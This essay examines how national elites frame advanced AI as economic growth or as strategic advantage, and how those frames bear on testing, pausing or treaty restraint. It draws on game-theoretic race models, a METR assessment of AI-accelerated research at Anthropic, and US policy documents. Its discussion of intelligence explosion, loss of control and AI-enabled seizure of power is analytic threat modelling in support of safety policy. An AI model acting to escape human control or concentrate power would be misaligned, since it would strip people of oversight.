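# How national elites describe AI, as economic growth or as strategic advantage, and what this does to their willingness to restrain it

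## The two descriptions of AI and the kinds of restraint at issue

Governments, companies and researchers describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. Some present it as a technology like electricity, which makes countries richer as firms, hospitals and public offices learn to use it. Others present its development as a contest in which the first country to build sufficiently advanced systems gains lasting power over the rest. The choice between these descriptions matters for policy because advanced AI also carries dangers. To limit them, a country may have to test, delay or give up systems that it could otherwise build, and its elites have to be willing to do so. "Elites" here means the officials, legislators, policy experts, company leaders and leading researchers who can influence national AI policy.

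Whether people see AI as a contest or as a source of growth does not fully determine whether they will restrain it. Someone who takes the contest seriously may also want it stopped, because losing control of a hastily built system would hurt the country that built it. Someone who thinks only of growth may object even to sensible rules, seeing every rule as a burden.

### Frames, beliefs and motives

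A frame describes an issue in a way that selects what is at stake and so suggests what to do about it. The growth frame describes AI as a technology whose value comes from wide use across the economy, with gains that many countries can share. The advantage frame describes AI as a contest in which the first country to build sufficiently advanced systems gains lasting dominance. President Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), is an example of the advantage frame.

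Frames are what people say, beliefs are what they expect to happen, and motives are what they want. A single sentence rarely reveals more than the frame. For example, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay opposing AI safety regulation in which the American investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". This is plainly the advantage frame, but the quotation doesn't show how likely he thinks that outcome is, or whether his fear of China or his dislike of regulation came first. As an investor in AI companies, he has a financial reason to oppose regulation whatever China does.

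The evidence on elites therefore needs to be sorted by what it can reveal. Speeches and strategy papers show how elites frame AI. Confidential surveys come closer to showing what they believe, and lobbying records come closer to showing their motives, though people can distort the truth in both.

### AI as a source of growth

The growth frame draws on an idea from economic history, the general-purpose technology. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most sectors, combines well with other inventions and raises productivity as industries adopt it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding built a theory of national power on this idea in a 2024 book. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, explains the theory and criticizes its weak points.

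Ding argues that power comes more from diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, public services and other countries, than from being first to invent, and that diffusion through its own economy matters most for a rising power. This argument opposes the view that a country rises by dominating a new "leading sector", such as chemicals in the 1880s or consumer electronics in the 1980s. Germany had the top chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more because machine tools and basic chemical processes spread through many American industries. A century later, Japan led in key electronics sectors, and in the early 1990s its output per head reached about 85% of the American level. But computers spread faster and more widely in the United States, which then had the productivity boom.

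Ding attributes the difference to "skill infrastructure", the institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply a new technology in their own trades. In the first industrial revolution these were mechanics' institutes with evening lectures, and in the computer age, university computer science departments. Ding concludes that the United States is well placed to spread AI through its economy, but that its policymakers fixate on stopping advanced inventions from leaking to China.

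Rivalry still matters in Ding's theory, which is about how great powers overtake one another, but it plays out over a longer period. If the gains from AI arrive over decades, a country loses very little power by spending a few months testing a new model. It would lose much more from rules that keep hospitals or banks from adopting AI. The theory therefore supports some kinds of restraint more than others, and an official focused on growth could cite it against regulation as easily as for it.

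Among the reviewers, Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance, and that no politician has an incentive to plan for benefits decades away. Ding answers that researchers have begun to identify such technologies early, for instance from the vocabulary of patents, and that leaders can at least avoid self-inflicted harm such as turning away Chinese students. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and might drive its own diffusion. Ding's reply leaves that question open. It matters because diffusion in Ding's cases had to wait for trained people, and AI that could do the engineering itself might not. The advantage frame starts from that possibility.

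### AI as a route to dominance

The central term of the advantage frame, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this definition to explain why a contest for AI differs from ordinary economic competition. A race needs a finishing line, and decisive advantage provides one. By contrast, "there is no GDP race", because a country that grows more slowly than its neighbour has not lost for good and may catch up.

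The argument for expecting dominance goes from today's AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), then to superintelligence, and then to dominance, and sceptics object to each step. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost all such tasks.

It begins with AI taking over AI research. Models already write much of the code that developers use to build and test new models, which Rendall and colleagues see as arguably the start of a self-reinforcing cycle. It is unclear how much of the research AI can take over, because research also involves choosing questions and judging ambiguous results. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence so far comes from tasks with clear answers.

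Progress then accelerates, because better AI does better research, which produces better AI. Writers call the extreme form of this self-improvement an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics doubt that the cycle will continue. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and adding researchers, human or artificial, does not add computing power. Good ideas also become harder to find once the easy ones are gone.

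Acceleration in turn turns a small lead into a large one. At an ordinary pace, a country six months ahead of another leads by half a year's progress. If AI makes research four times as fast for whoever has systems of a certain quality, the same six months yield what would ordinarily take two years. The usual reply is that the leader's methods will not stay secret, and a rival that steals or copies them need not repeat the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

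Finally, the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage. Many AI systems working together would speed up economic and technological progress, which the leader would turn into military superiority. It might, for example, cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding and destroying its missile submarines or by building an impenetrable missile defence. This step attracts the heaviest criticism. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat even attempts designed by a superintelligence. Other sceptics note that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement, production and training before it affects a war. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert essays from the University of Pennsylvania, records disagreement over whether AGI would overturn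 the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

The objection about procurement is close to a military version of Ding's theory, in which an invention confers power only once an organisation has absorbed it. The two frames therefore differ on how quickly a lead in the laboratory becomes a lead in factories and armed forces, a question that evidence could in principle settle.

Even if every step held, that would not be enough to establish the race argument, the claim that a country must not limit its own AI development because a rival would then get ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that the argument also requires believing that AGI is feasible soon, that national security depends on who gets it first, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. They dispute the last of these, and Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined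 to race to superintelligence.

The prospect of decisive advantage also gives countries reasons to be cautious. A country that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a motive to attack first. A leading country that rushes may lose control of the system it builds, and a small group inside the winning country could use the system to seize power. These dangers grow with the power of the technology, so people who think AI will be merely useful have less reason to worry about them.

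### Self-improvement in November 2026

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a leading American developer. Over eleven weeks, and without payment, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews.

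METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this on a combined score across many tests, which had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

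Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. The company explained that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". Competition thus limited what the public could learn about a development that affects everyone's safety.

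Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling implies. Cotra is on METR's staff but had no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through better algorithms, which get more out of each unit of it. If growth in computing power stays as it was, algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up, and they must then improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since both the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes labour (L) and computing power for experiments (E). In a simple model that gives them equal weight, the rate of discovery R follows

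R ∝ √L × √E

If E is unchanged, making discovery k times as fast requires k² times the labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also exhausts the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the present gain in labour is nearer to 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The formula can support either side. If AI is already multiplying research labour tenfold, better models may soon multiply it much further, and Cotra observes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But the square root limits the effect of added labour, since ten times the labour yields only about three times the discoveries. Which effect is larger depends on how fast the labour gain grows, and the public evidence does not settle that.

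Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

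These findings bear on only the early steps of the argument for dominance. METR studied one company, and when it included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to the tests, and neither explanation involves a growing lead. Someone who rejects the idea of decisive advantage because of production limits or nuclear deterrence can accept all of METR's numbers.

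### Race talk as a danger in itself

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about the advantage frame in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Their concerns included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush towards powerful AI that might encourage collaboration.

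Talk can do such harm by changing what others expect. If American officials announce a race, Chinese officials have reason to prepare for one, and their preparations then seem to confirm the announcement. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a later set of essays from Cambridge University think the arms-race frame is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but that a country's own conduct affects whether its opponent races.

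Evidence is needed to establish how strong this effect is. A government that has already decided to build advanced AI for its own reasons may largely ignore foreign rhetoric. It may also judge other countries by their spending, which is harder to fake.

### Kinds of restraint

Restraint means any limit that a country accepts on its own AI development. Its forms can be roughly ordered by strictness. The mildest is testing before release, in which a developer or a public agency checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking. Binding regulation goes further by attaching legal penalties to unsafe conduct. In a slowdown, developers deliberately take longer over each generation of models, and in a halt, they stop building systems beyond some level of capability. A treaty commits several states to a common limit and usually needs some way to verify compliance.

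A treaty is hard to rank because it could require anything from shared testing to a complete halt. It is placed at the top because it is the hardest to achieve. The Perry World House collection describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to separate civilian uses from military ones.

Support for one kind of restraint is weak evidence of support for a stricter one. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* compares the strategies that the United States and China published in July 2025 and finds that both provide for testing, while neither constrains development in advance. A country can test its AI systems while racing a rival, but it would lose ground if it halted development alone.

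Restraining a rival differs from restraining oneself. American controls on the export of advanced AI chips limit what China can build but not what American laboratories can build. Just Security traces much of the Biden administration's policy on these controls to the presumption that AI might soon improve itself rapidly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to include both refusing to slow oneself down and trying to slow competitors down. Backing chip controls therefore does not show that an official would accept limits at home. Such controls could still make restraint easier if the country that gains time from them uses it to work on safety. They could also convince the rival that it is in a race.

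A person can describe AI as a strategic advantage and still call for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Yet *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Documents also mix the two descriptions. The American plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, but much of it is about spreading AI through health care, energy, farming and finance.

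There are real examples of all four combinations of frame and attitude, so neither frame by definition implies support for restraint or opposition to it. The Chinese example reaches only the lowest rung of the ladder, and the American one covers only the plan's adoption measures, not its language of dominance.

| | Supports restraint at home | Opposes restraint at home |
|---|---|---|
| Growth frame | China's plan of July 2025 promotes AI in industry, health care and farming, and calls for timely risk assessment and tiered management, as Just Security reports. | The American plan of July 2025 seeks faster adoption through test settings where companies can try AI tools without the full regulations, as Just Security reports. |
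| Advantage frame | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for the sake of argument that AGI brings decisive strategic advantage, and still reject racing as against every country's interest. | Andreessen names Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation, which Transformer quotes. |

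## What formal models say about stakes, risk and restraint

How elites frame AI can affect decisions about restraining it by changing how much a country expects to gain from building advanced AI first, or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Formal models assign numbers to these expectations and calculate what a self-interested state would do. Most use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

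### The prize and the risk

Consider two states that each choose between racing to build the most advanced AI and restraining themselves. If both restrain, each gets a benefit R. If one races alone, it gets a larger benefit W with probability 1 − p. With probability p it loses control of what it builds, and both states suffer a loss D. The lone racer can expect

(1 − p)W − pD

so it prefers mutual restraint when

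p ≥ (W − R) / (W + D)

The numerator is what the state gives up by restraining AI, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

An example with invented numbers shows how a frame affects the threshold for restraint. In the advantage frame, the prize is large (W = 100) and a country that holds back keeps little of it (R = 10). If the loss from catastrophe is D = 200, the threshold is 90/300, or 0.30. A person who sees the stakes this way would give up racing only if they put the chance of catastrophe at 30% or more.

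In the growth frame, a country that holds back keeps most of the value, because hospitals and factories can keep adopting existing systems while frontier development stops. With W = 12, R = 9 and the same D, the threshold is 3/212, so a risk above about 1.4% is enough to justify restraint.

Two officials who agree that the risk is 5% would therefore disagree about policy. The one who sees AI as strategic advantage would prefer racing alone (worth 85) to mutual restraint (worth 10), while the one who sees it as economic growth would prefer mutual restraint (worth 9) to racing alone (worth 1.4).

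But they may well disagree about the risk, because the frame also influences p. Someone who thinks of AI as a new kind of electricity has little reason to expect it to escape human control. If they put p at 0.1%, racing is worth about 11.8 to them, and they will refuse a restraint that would have required them to give up very little. They may also picture a milder catastrophe, such as a run of industrial accidents. Lowering D to 20 raises their threshold to about 9%.

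The advantage frame tends to raise the perceived risk, since the dangers of AI grow with its power. A person who expects AI to bring dominance has a reason to take catastrophe seriously, and at a perceived risk of 40% would choose restraint despite the prize. Restraint gives up little under the growth frame, so even a very low perceived risk would justify it, but the frame may keep the perceived risk lower still. The advantage frame makes restraint a much larger sacrifice but also supplies a strong reason for it.

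The threshold also depends on the kind of restraint proposed. If restraint means only a few months of testing before release, a country with growth-frame stakes might keep 11.9 of its 12. The threshold then falls to about 0.05%, so the official who puts the risk at 0.1% would accept testing but still reject a halt.

### When the rival may race

Now suppose the rival races instead of holding back. A state that restrains itself then loses L from falling behind if the rival succeeds, and D if the rival causes a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −(1 − p)L − pD. If racing too would give the state an even chance of winning and leave the total risk unchanged, its expected payoff from racing would be (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD.

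The catastrophe term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels out, and racing is better whenever W and L are positive. A state that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, however dangerous it thinks racing is. The size of the risk affects the state's choice only when it expects the rival to hold back.

The table gives one state's expected payoffs with advantage-frame stakes and L = 100.

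| Outcome for one state | Risk of 10% | Risk of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 70 | −20 |
| Both race | −20 | −80 |
| It restrains while the rival races | −110 | −140 |

At a risk of 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. At a risk of 40%, it is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each state does best to restrain if the other restrains and to race if the other races, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

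*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same result with nearly the same model. It sets the value of mutual restraint at zero, so restraint becomes stable when the risk of catastrophe reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race, L, does not appear in the formula, so fear of losing, however strong, cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

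L does affect how much trust the states need. At a risk of 40%, a state with the payoffs in the table should restrain itself only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. If L doubles to 200, it has to be three-quarters sure. A politician who describes falling behind as a national disaster therefore raises how sure people must be of the rival's restraint before they accept any agreement, even if they already think the race is too dangerous to run.

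The assumption so far that a second racer adds no risk is doubtful, because two hurried projects offer more chances of failure than one. Suppose the rival's racing alone carries a 5% risk. With growth-frame stakes and a small loss from falling behind (L = 3), a state should hold back even while its rival races if joining in would raise the total risk above about 8.5%. With advantage-frame stakes, the threshold is 52.5%. The growth frame can therefore justify stopping unilaterally, but the advantage frame almost never does.

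### How rivalry and information affect safety

The worked model lets states choose only whether to race. In practice they also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice as a competition between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

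A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the safety level follows from a simple balance. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when

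s = μ / (e × n)

with full safety if this comes to 1 or more. Greater enmity and more teams both reduce safety. A larger μ raises it, because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting. The table gives the probability of disaster from the authors' formulas for μ = 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
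| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity (e) is the part of the model closest to whether someone frames AI as economic growth or strategic advantage. It is low for someone who expects the gains from AI to spread across borders and near 1 for someone who expects the winner to dominate. With two teams, halving enmity lowers the risk in every column.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. A team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. This is a concern for verification proposals, which would require states to learn more about each other. However, the teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to compete. In an assurance game, information can also create the trust that keeps both sides from racing.

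The model is also biased towards racing, because no team can decline to build and, at maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than losing the race. It would not describe a government that considered human extinction much worse than Chinese or American dominance.

### The shared cost of acceleration

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI. The first to do so gains A, and the other gains a smaller positive amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half,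 of finishing first.

By accelerating against a cautious rival, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it. The authors find a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game, which they call a coordination game, when c is the larger. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, for instance, acceleration is worth 20, and restraint becomes stable once the expected cost of the danger exceeds that.

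B rises with what a latecomer can gain by adopting AI that others invented. As B rises, the difference between A and B shrinks, and it takes less danger to make restraint rational. If Ding's historical argument that adoption matters more than invention is correct, B is large and the part of A that comes purely from being first is smaller.

In a longer version the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and they earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Write g for the gain from accelerating, (0.5 − x)(A − B), and a for the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Let r₁ be a country's interim return when both keep to the baseline, and r₂ its return when it accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is stable if

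a(g − c) < (1 − a)(r₁ − r₂)

Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in each round among the conditions that help cooperation, because interim returns then count for more. This holds if the prize, g, exceeds the danger, c, and caution brings better interim returns. Their formula implies the reverse if c exceeds g and acceleration brings better interim returns. For example, if g = 20, c = 30 and the country that accelerates has an interim advantage of 5, restraint is stable only if the chance of AGI in each round is above one third. Announcing that AGI is near can therefore weaken restraint among people who think the prize outweighs the danger and strengthen it among people who think the opposite.

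Repetition also lets countries punish acceleration. If each country keeps to the baseline only until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good, the threat can hold both back. According to the study, this works only if each can detect what the other is doing, and incentives will favour acceleration until countries share an understanding of the dangers and have some way to coordinate. RAND's newsletter item announcing the study in December, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), presents both competition and cooperation as open to Washington and Beijing, although the study's title names only the prisoner's dilemma.

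*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), suggests that economic stakes alone do not produce restraint. It begins with a game in which cooperation gives the United States and China the highest economic growth, yet each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding destabilising new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating danger of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

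### A moratorium out of self-interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Critics replied that no state would keep to such a ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tested that objection with a model in which two states either race or pause. Two of its seven authors work at the Institute.

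They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they take from surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − v, where v is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). C is the cost of catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win. The model also includes the leader's head start and a quantity σ for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With s = 0.85 as the safety of a racing state, q as the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and k = (1 − s)/σ, a state pauses in reply to a pause if

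C ≥ vq(1 − e⁻ᵏ)/(1 − s) − 1

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. It pauses even if the rival races if

C ≥ svq(eᵏ − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

For two equally capable states (q = 0.5), the formulas give these thresholds.

| | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (v = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (v = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
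| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (v = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds they are in an assurance game, and above the higher one both pause without needing to trust each other. Even if the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable once leaders think catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A state has less reason to risk a sprint when it doubts the sprint would succeed, so confident talk of imminent superintelligence encourages racing.

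If one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale, with v = 1 and σ = 0.1, it has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The leader is then willing to pause if the other does. The laggard will pause only if it puts C at 3.6 or more, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call the outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races "subversion". For both to pause, the laggard has to fear catastrophe more than the leader does.

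The term "moratorium" is also loose here, since two states that both pause in the model keep competing at full safety until one of them wins. This fits a ban that lasts until superintelligence is safe, but not a permanent ban, under which neither state would win the prize.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI has been rising. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is weak evidence of how much harm governments expect. A government can fund an institute that tests models and still believe that victory is worth the risk. Most of the official acts they cite also date from 2023 and 2024, before the United States adopted its "Winning the Race" plan.

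### The case against racing and the reply

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that supporters of racing assume and change them one at a time. The starting payoffs are 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

The dangers of AI include loss of control, the misuse of obedient AI by a small group, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical work on making AI obey its designers addresses only the first. The others require laws, agreements and changes in institutions, which take time that a race does not allow. Safety research also depends on being able to stop, since a test that reveals a dangerous system achieves little if the developer cannot pause. And if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers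 have half as long to study each generation of systems. These considerations lower the value of a mutual race in the formal model from 2 to 1.

Next they question how much a state would gain by winning the race. A lead of one step in capability may not give dominance over a rival only slightly behind, and the rival can steal or sabotage the leader's work. Very rapid self-improvement might widen the lead, but it would also increase the chance that no government controlled the result. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Finally they argue that cooperation, backed by verification and penalties, would bring benefits of its own, and they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which produces an assurance game.

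The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the last change assumes that cooperation would work, which opponents of the paper's argument deny. The paper is also oddly cautious in applying the added risk only to a mutual race, since a state that races alone can lose control of its AI too. In the worked model, the lone racer's risk is what makes restraint rational, so counting it would strengthen the paper's case. However, being left behind is still worth 0 and a mutual race 1, so racing remains the best reply to a rival that races. The paper takes no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race.

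In the worked model, sanctions that reduce a lone racer's payoff by 60 lower the advantage-frame threshold from 30% to 10%. The paper acknowledges that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement this strong.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out a tension in the advantage frame. It assumes that the winner of a race gains a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. These assumptions motivate the race, but they also make its dangers severe. Describing the technology as all-powerful therefore raises D as well as W.

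Rendall and colleagues describe three risks for a country that races: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control to the AI. They point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as one counts missiles, so two governments may each believe they would win a war. A race would also shorten decision times and tempt weaker nuclear powers to automate launch decisions. They do not predict a preventive war, partly because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That disbelief makes an attack less likely, but it also leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control. In the worked model, the growth frame has the same two effects.

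The moratorium model and both papers against racing share an author, Dung, and all three draw on Armstrong and colleagues, so these works are not independent confirmations.

Supporters of racing can accept that the technology is dangerous and still argue for staying ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to keep its lead over China, argued that a comfortable lead gives "room to maneuver". The leader can use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, which a country in a close contest cannot do. If safety research also needs the most advanced systems, slowing AI development everywhere would slow that research too.

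The models partly support this. When every team in *Racing to the Precipice* knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so a larger lead allows more safety. In the moratorium model, the leader is also more willing than its rival to pause. But at maximum enmity a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3, and halving enmity doubles that to 0.6. A government that regards its rival's success as a catastrophe will therefore give up less of its lead for safety than one that could tolerate that success. Both models take the lead as given, so they leave out the risks a country runs to gain one and the chance that its rival speeds up in response.

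Rendall and colleagues also object to Aschenbrenner's plan on political grounds. The plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war, and the American government to want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to do so.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps also defends speed, in the Perry World House collection. She argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals have, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Speed and openness are also hard to combine, because a country that races has good reason to keep its methods secret.

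The most robust argument for racing is that a rival's restraint may be impossible to verify. A state that expects its rival to race should race as well in every model here, except those in which a catastrophe would be very damaging or a second racer adds risk. Someone who fears superintelligence and distrusts Beijing can reach that conclusion without a logical error. A reliable way to verify China's restraint, or evidence that China is not racing, could change their mind.

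### The payoffs that leaders perceive

None of these models shows what leaders believe the payoffs to be. Modelers choose the payoff values, or derive the ranges in which restraint would be rational, and their conclusions depend on those values. Karl Mueller, also in the Perry World House volume, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of what it can do. For example, a government may prepare to strike first because it fears a weapon that will never exist.

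The models also tend to give both sides the same view of the game. Abraham and colleagues give the two countries identical perceptions of benefit and risk, and combine the rewards of inventing AI with the rewards of spreading it. They list both choices as limitations and mention evidence that the United States may concentrate on frontier models while China concentrates on adoption.

Different perceptions can cause a race that one side does not want. Suppose both governments put the risk at 5%, but one sees the stakes as strategic advantage and the other sees them as economic growth. The growth-minded government would restrain AI if its rival did, but the other races in either case. If a second racer adds little risk, the growth-minded government's best reply is to race too.

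A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues note that a governing party with an election every four years may prefer policies that are bad for the country in the long run. A reader commenting on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a personal choice between dying and living almost forever. Such a leader could rationally accept a risk that would be foolish for the country. The head of a company who stands to gain a fortune from being first might do the same.

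Finally, the models treat the payoffs as the cause of the decision, but a government may decide first and describe the payoffs to fit. If it wants to race to gain investment or votes, it can claim that the prize is huge and the risk modest. Racing will then be the best choice in the models, whether or not the government believes those claims.

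## How American officials and technologists describe AI

American officials of both parties have described AI as a competition with China since at least 2021, but disagree about how to win it. Some think the winner will be whoever builds AGI first. Others think it will be the country whose chips and models the rest of the world uses, or whose armed forces adopt new models fastest. An official who talks of a "race" may therefore be describing AI as economic growth, as strategic advantage, or as both.

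### From competitiveness to AGI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials, sent its final report to Congress in 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that the United States was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China", and feared that AI tools would be weapons of first resort in future wars.

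Much of their argument nevertheless uses the growth frame. Schmidt and Work called AI the most powerful tool in generations for benefiting humanity, and they wanted countries to "race together" towards goals such as new vaccines. They complained mainly that the American government adopted AI too slowly. They asked for $40 billion for research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, and a new academy to train technical staff for public service. NSCAI's *Chapter 9* predicts that world leadership will go to the country with the most resilient and productive economy, which is close to Ding's theory. The opening letter does not mention AGI or self-improvement.

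Schmidt and Work wanted standards to protect privacy and rules for responsible military use, but they proposed no limit on how capable American systems could become. The commission thought the United States could compete with China while keeping some joint research and technology trade, Klein reported in the *South China Morning Post*. But it recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

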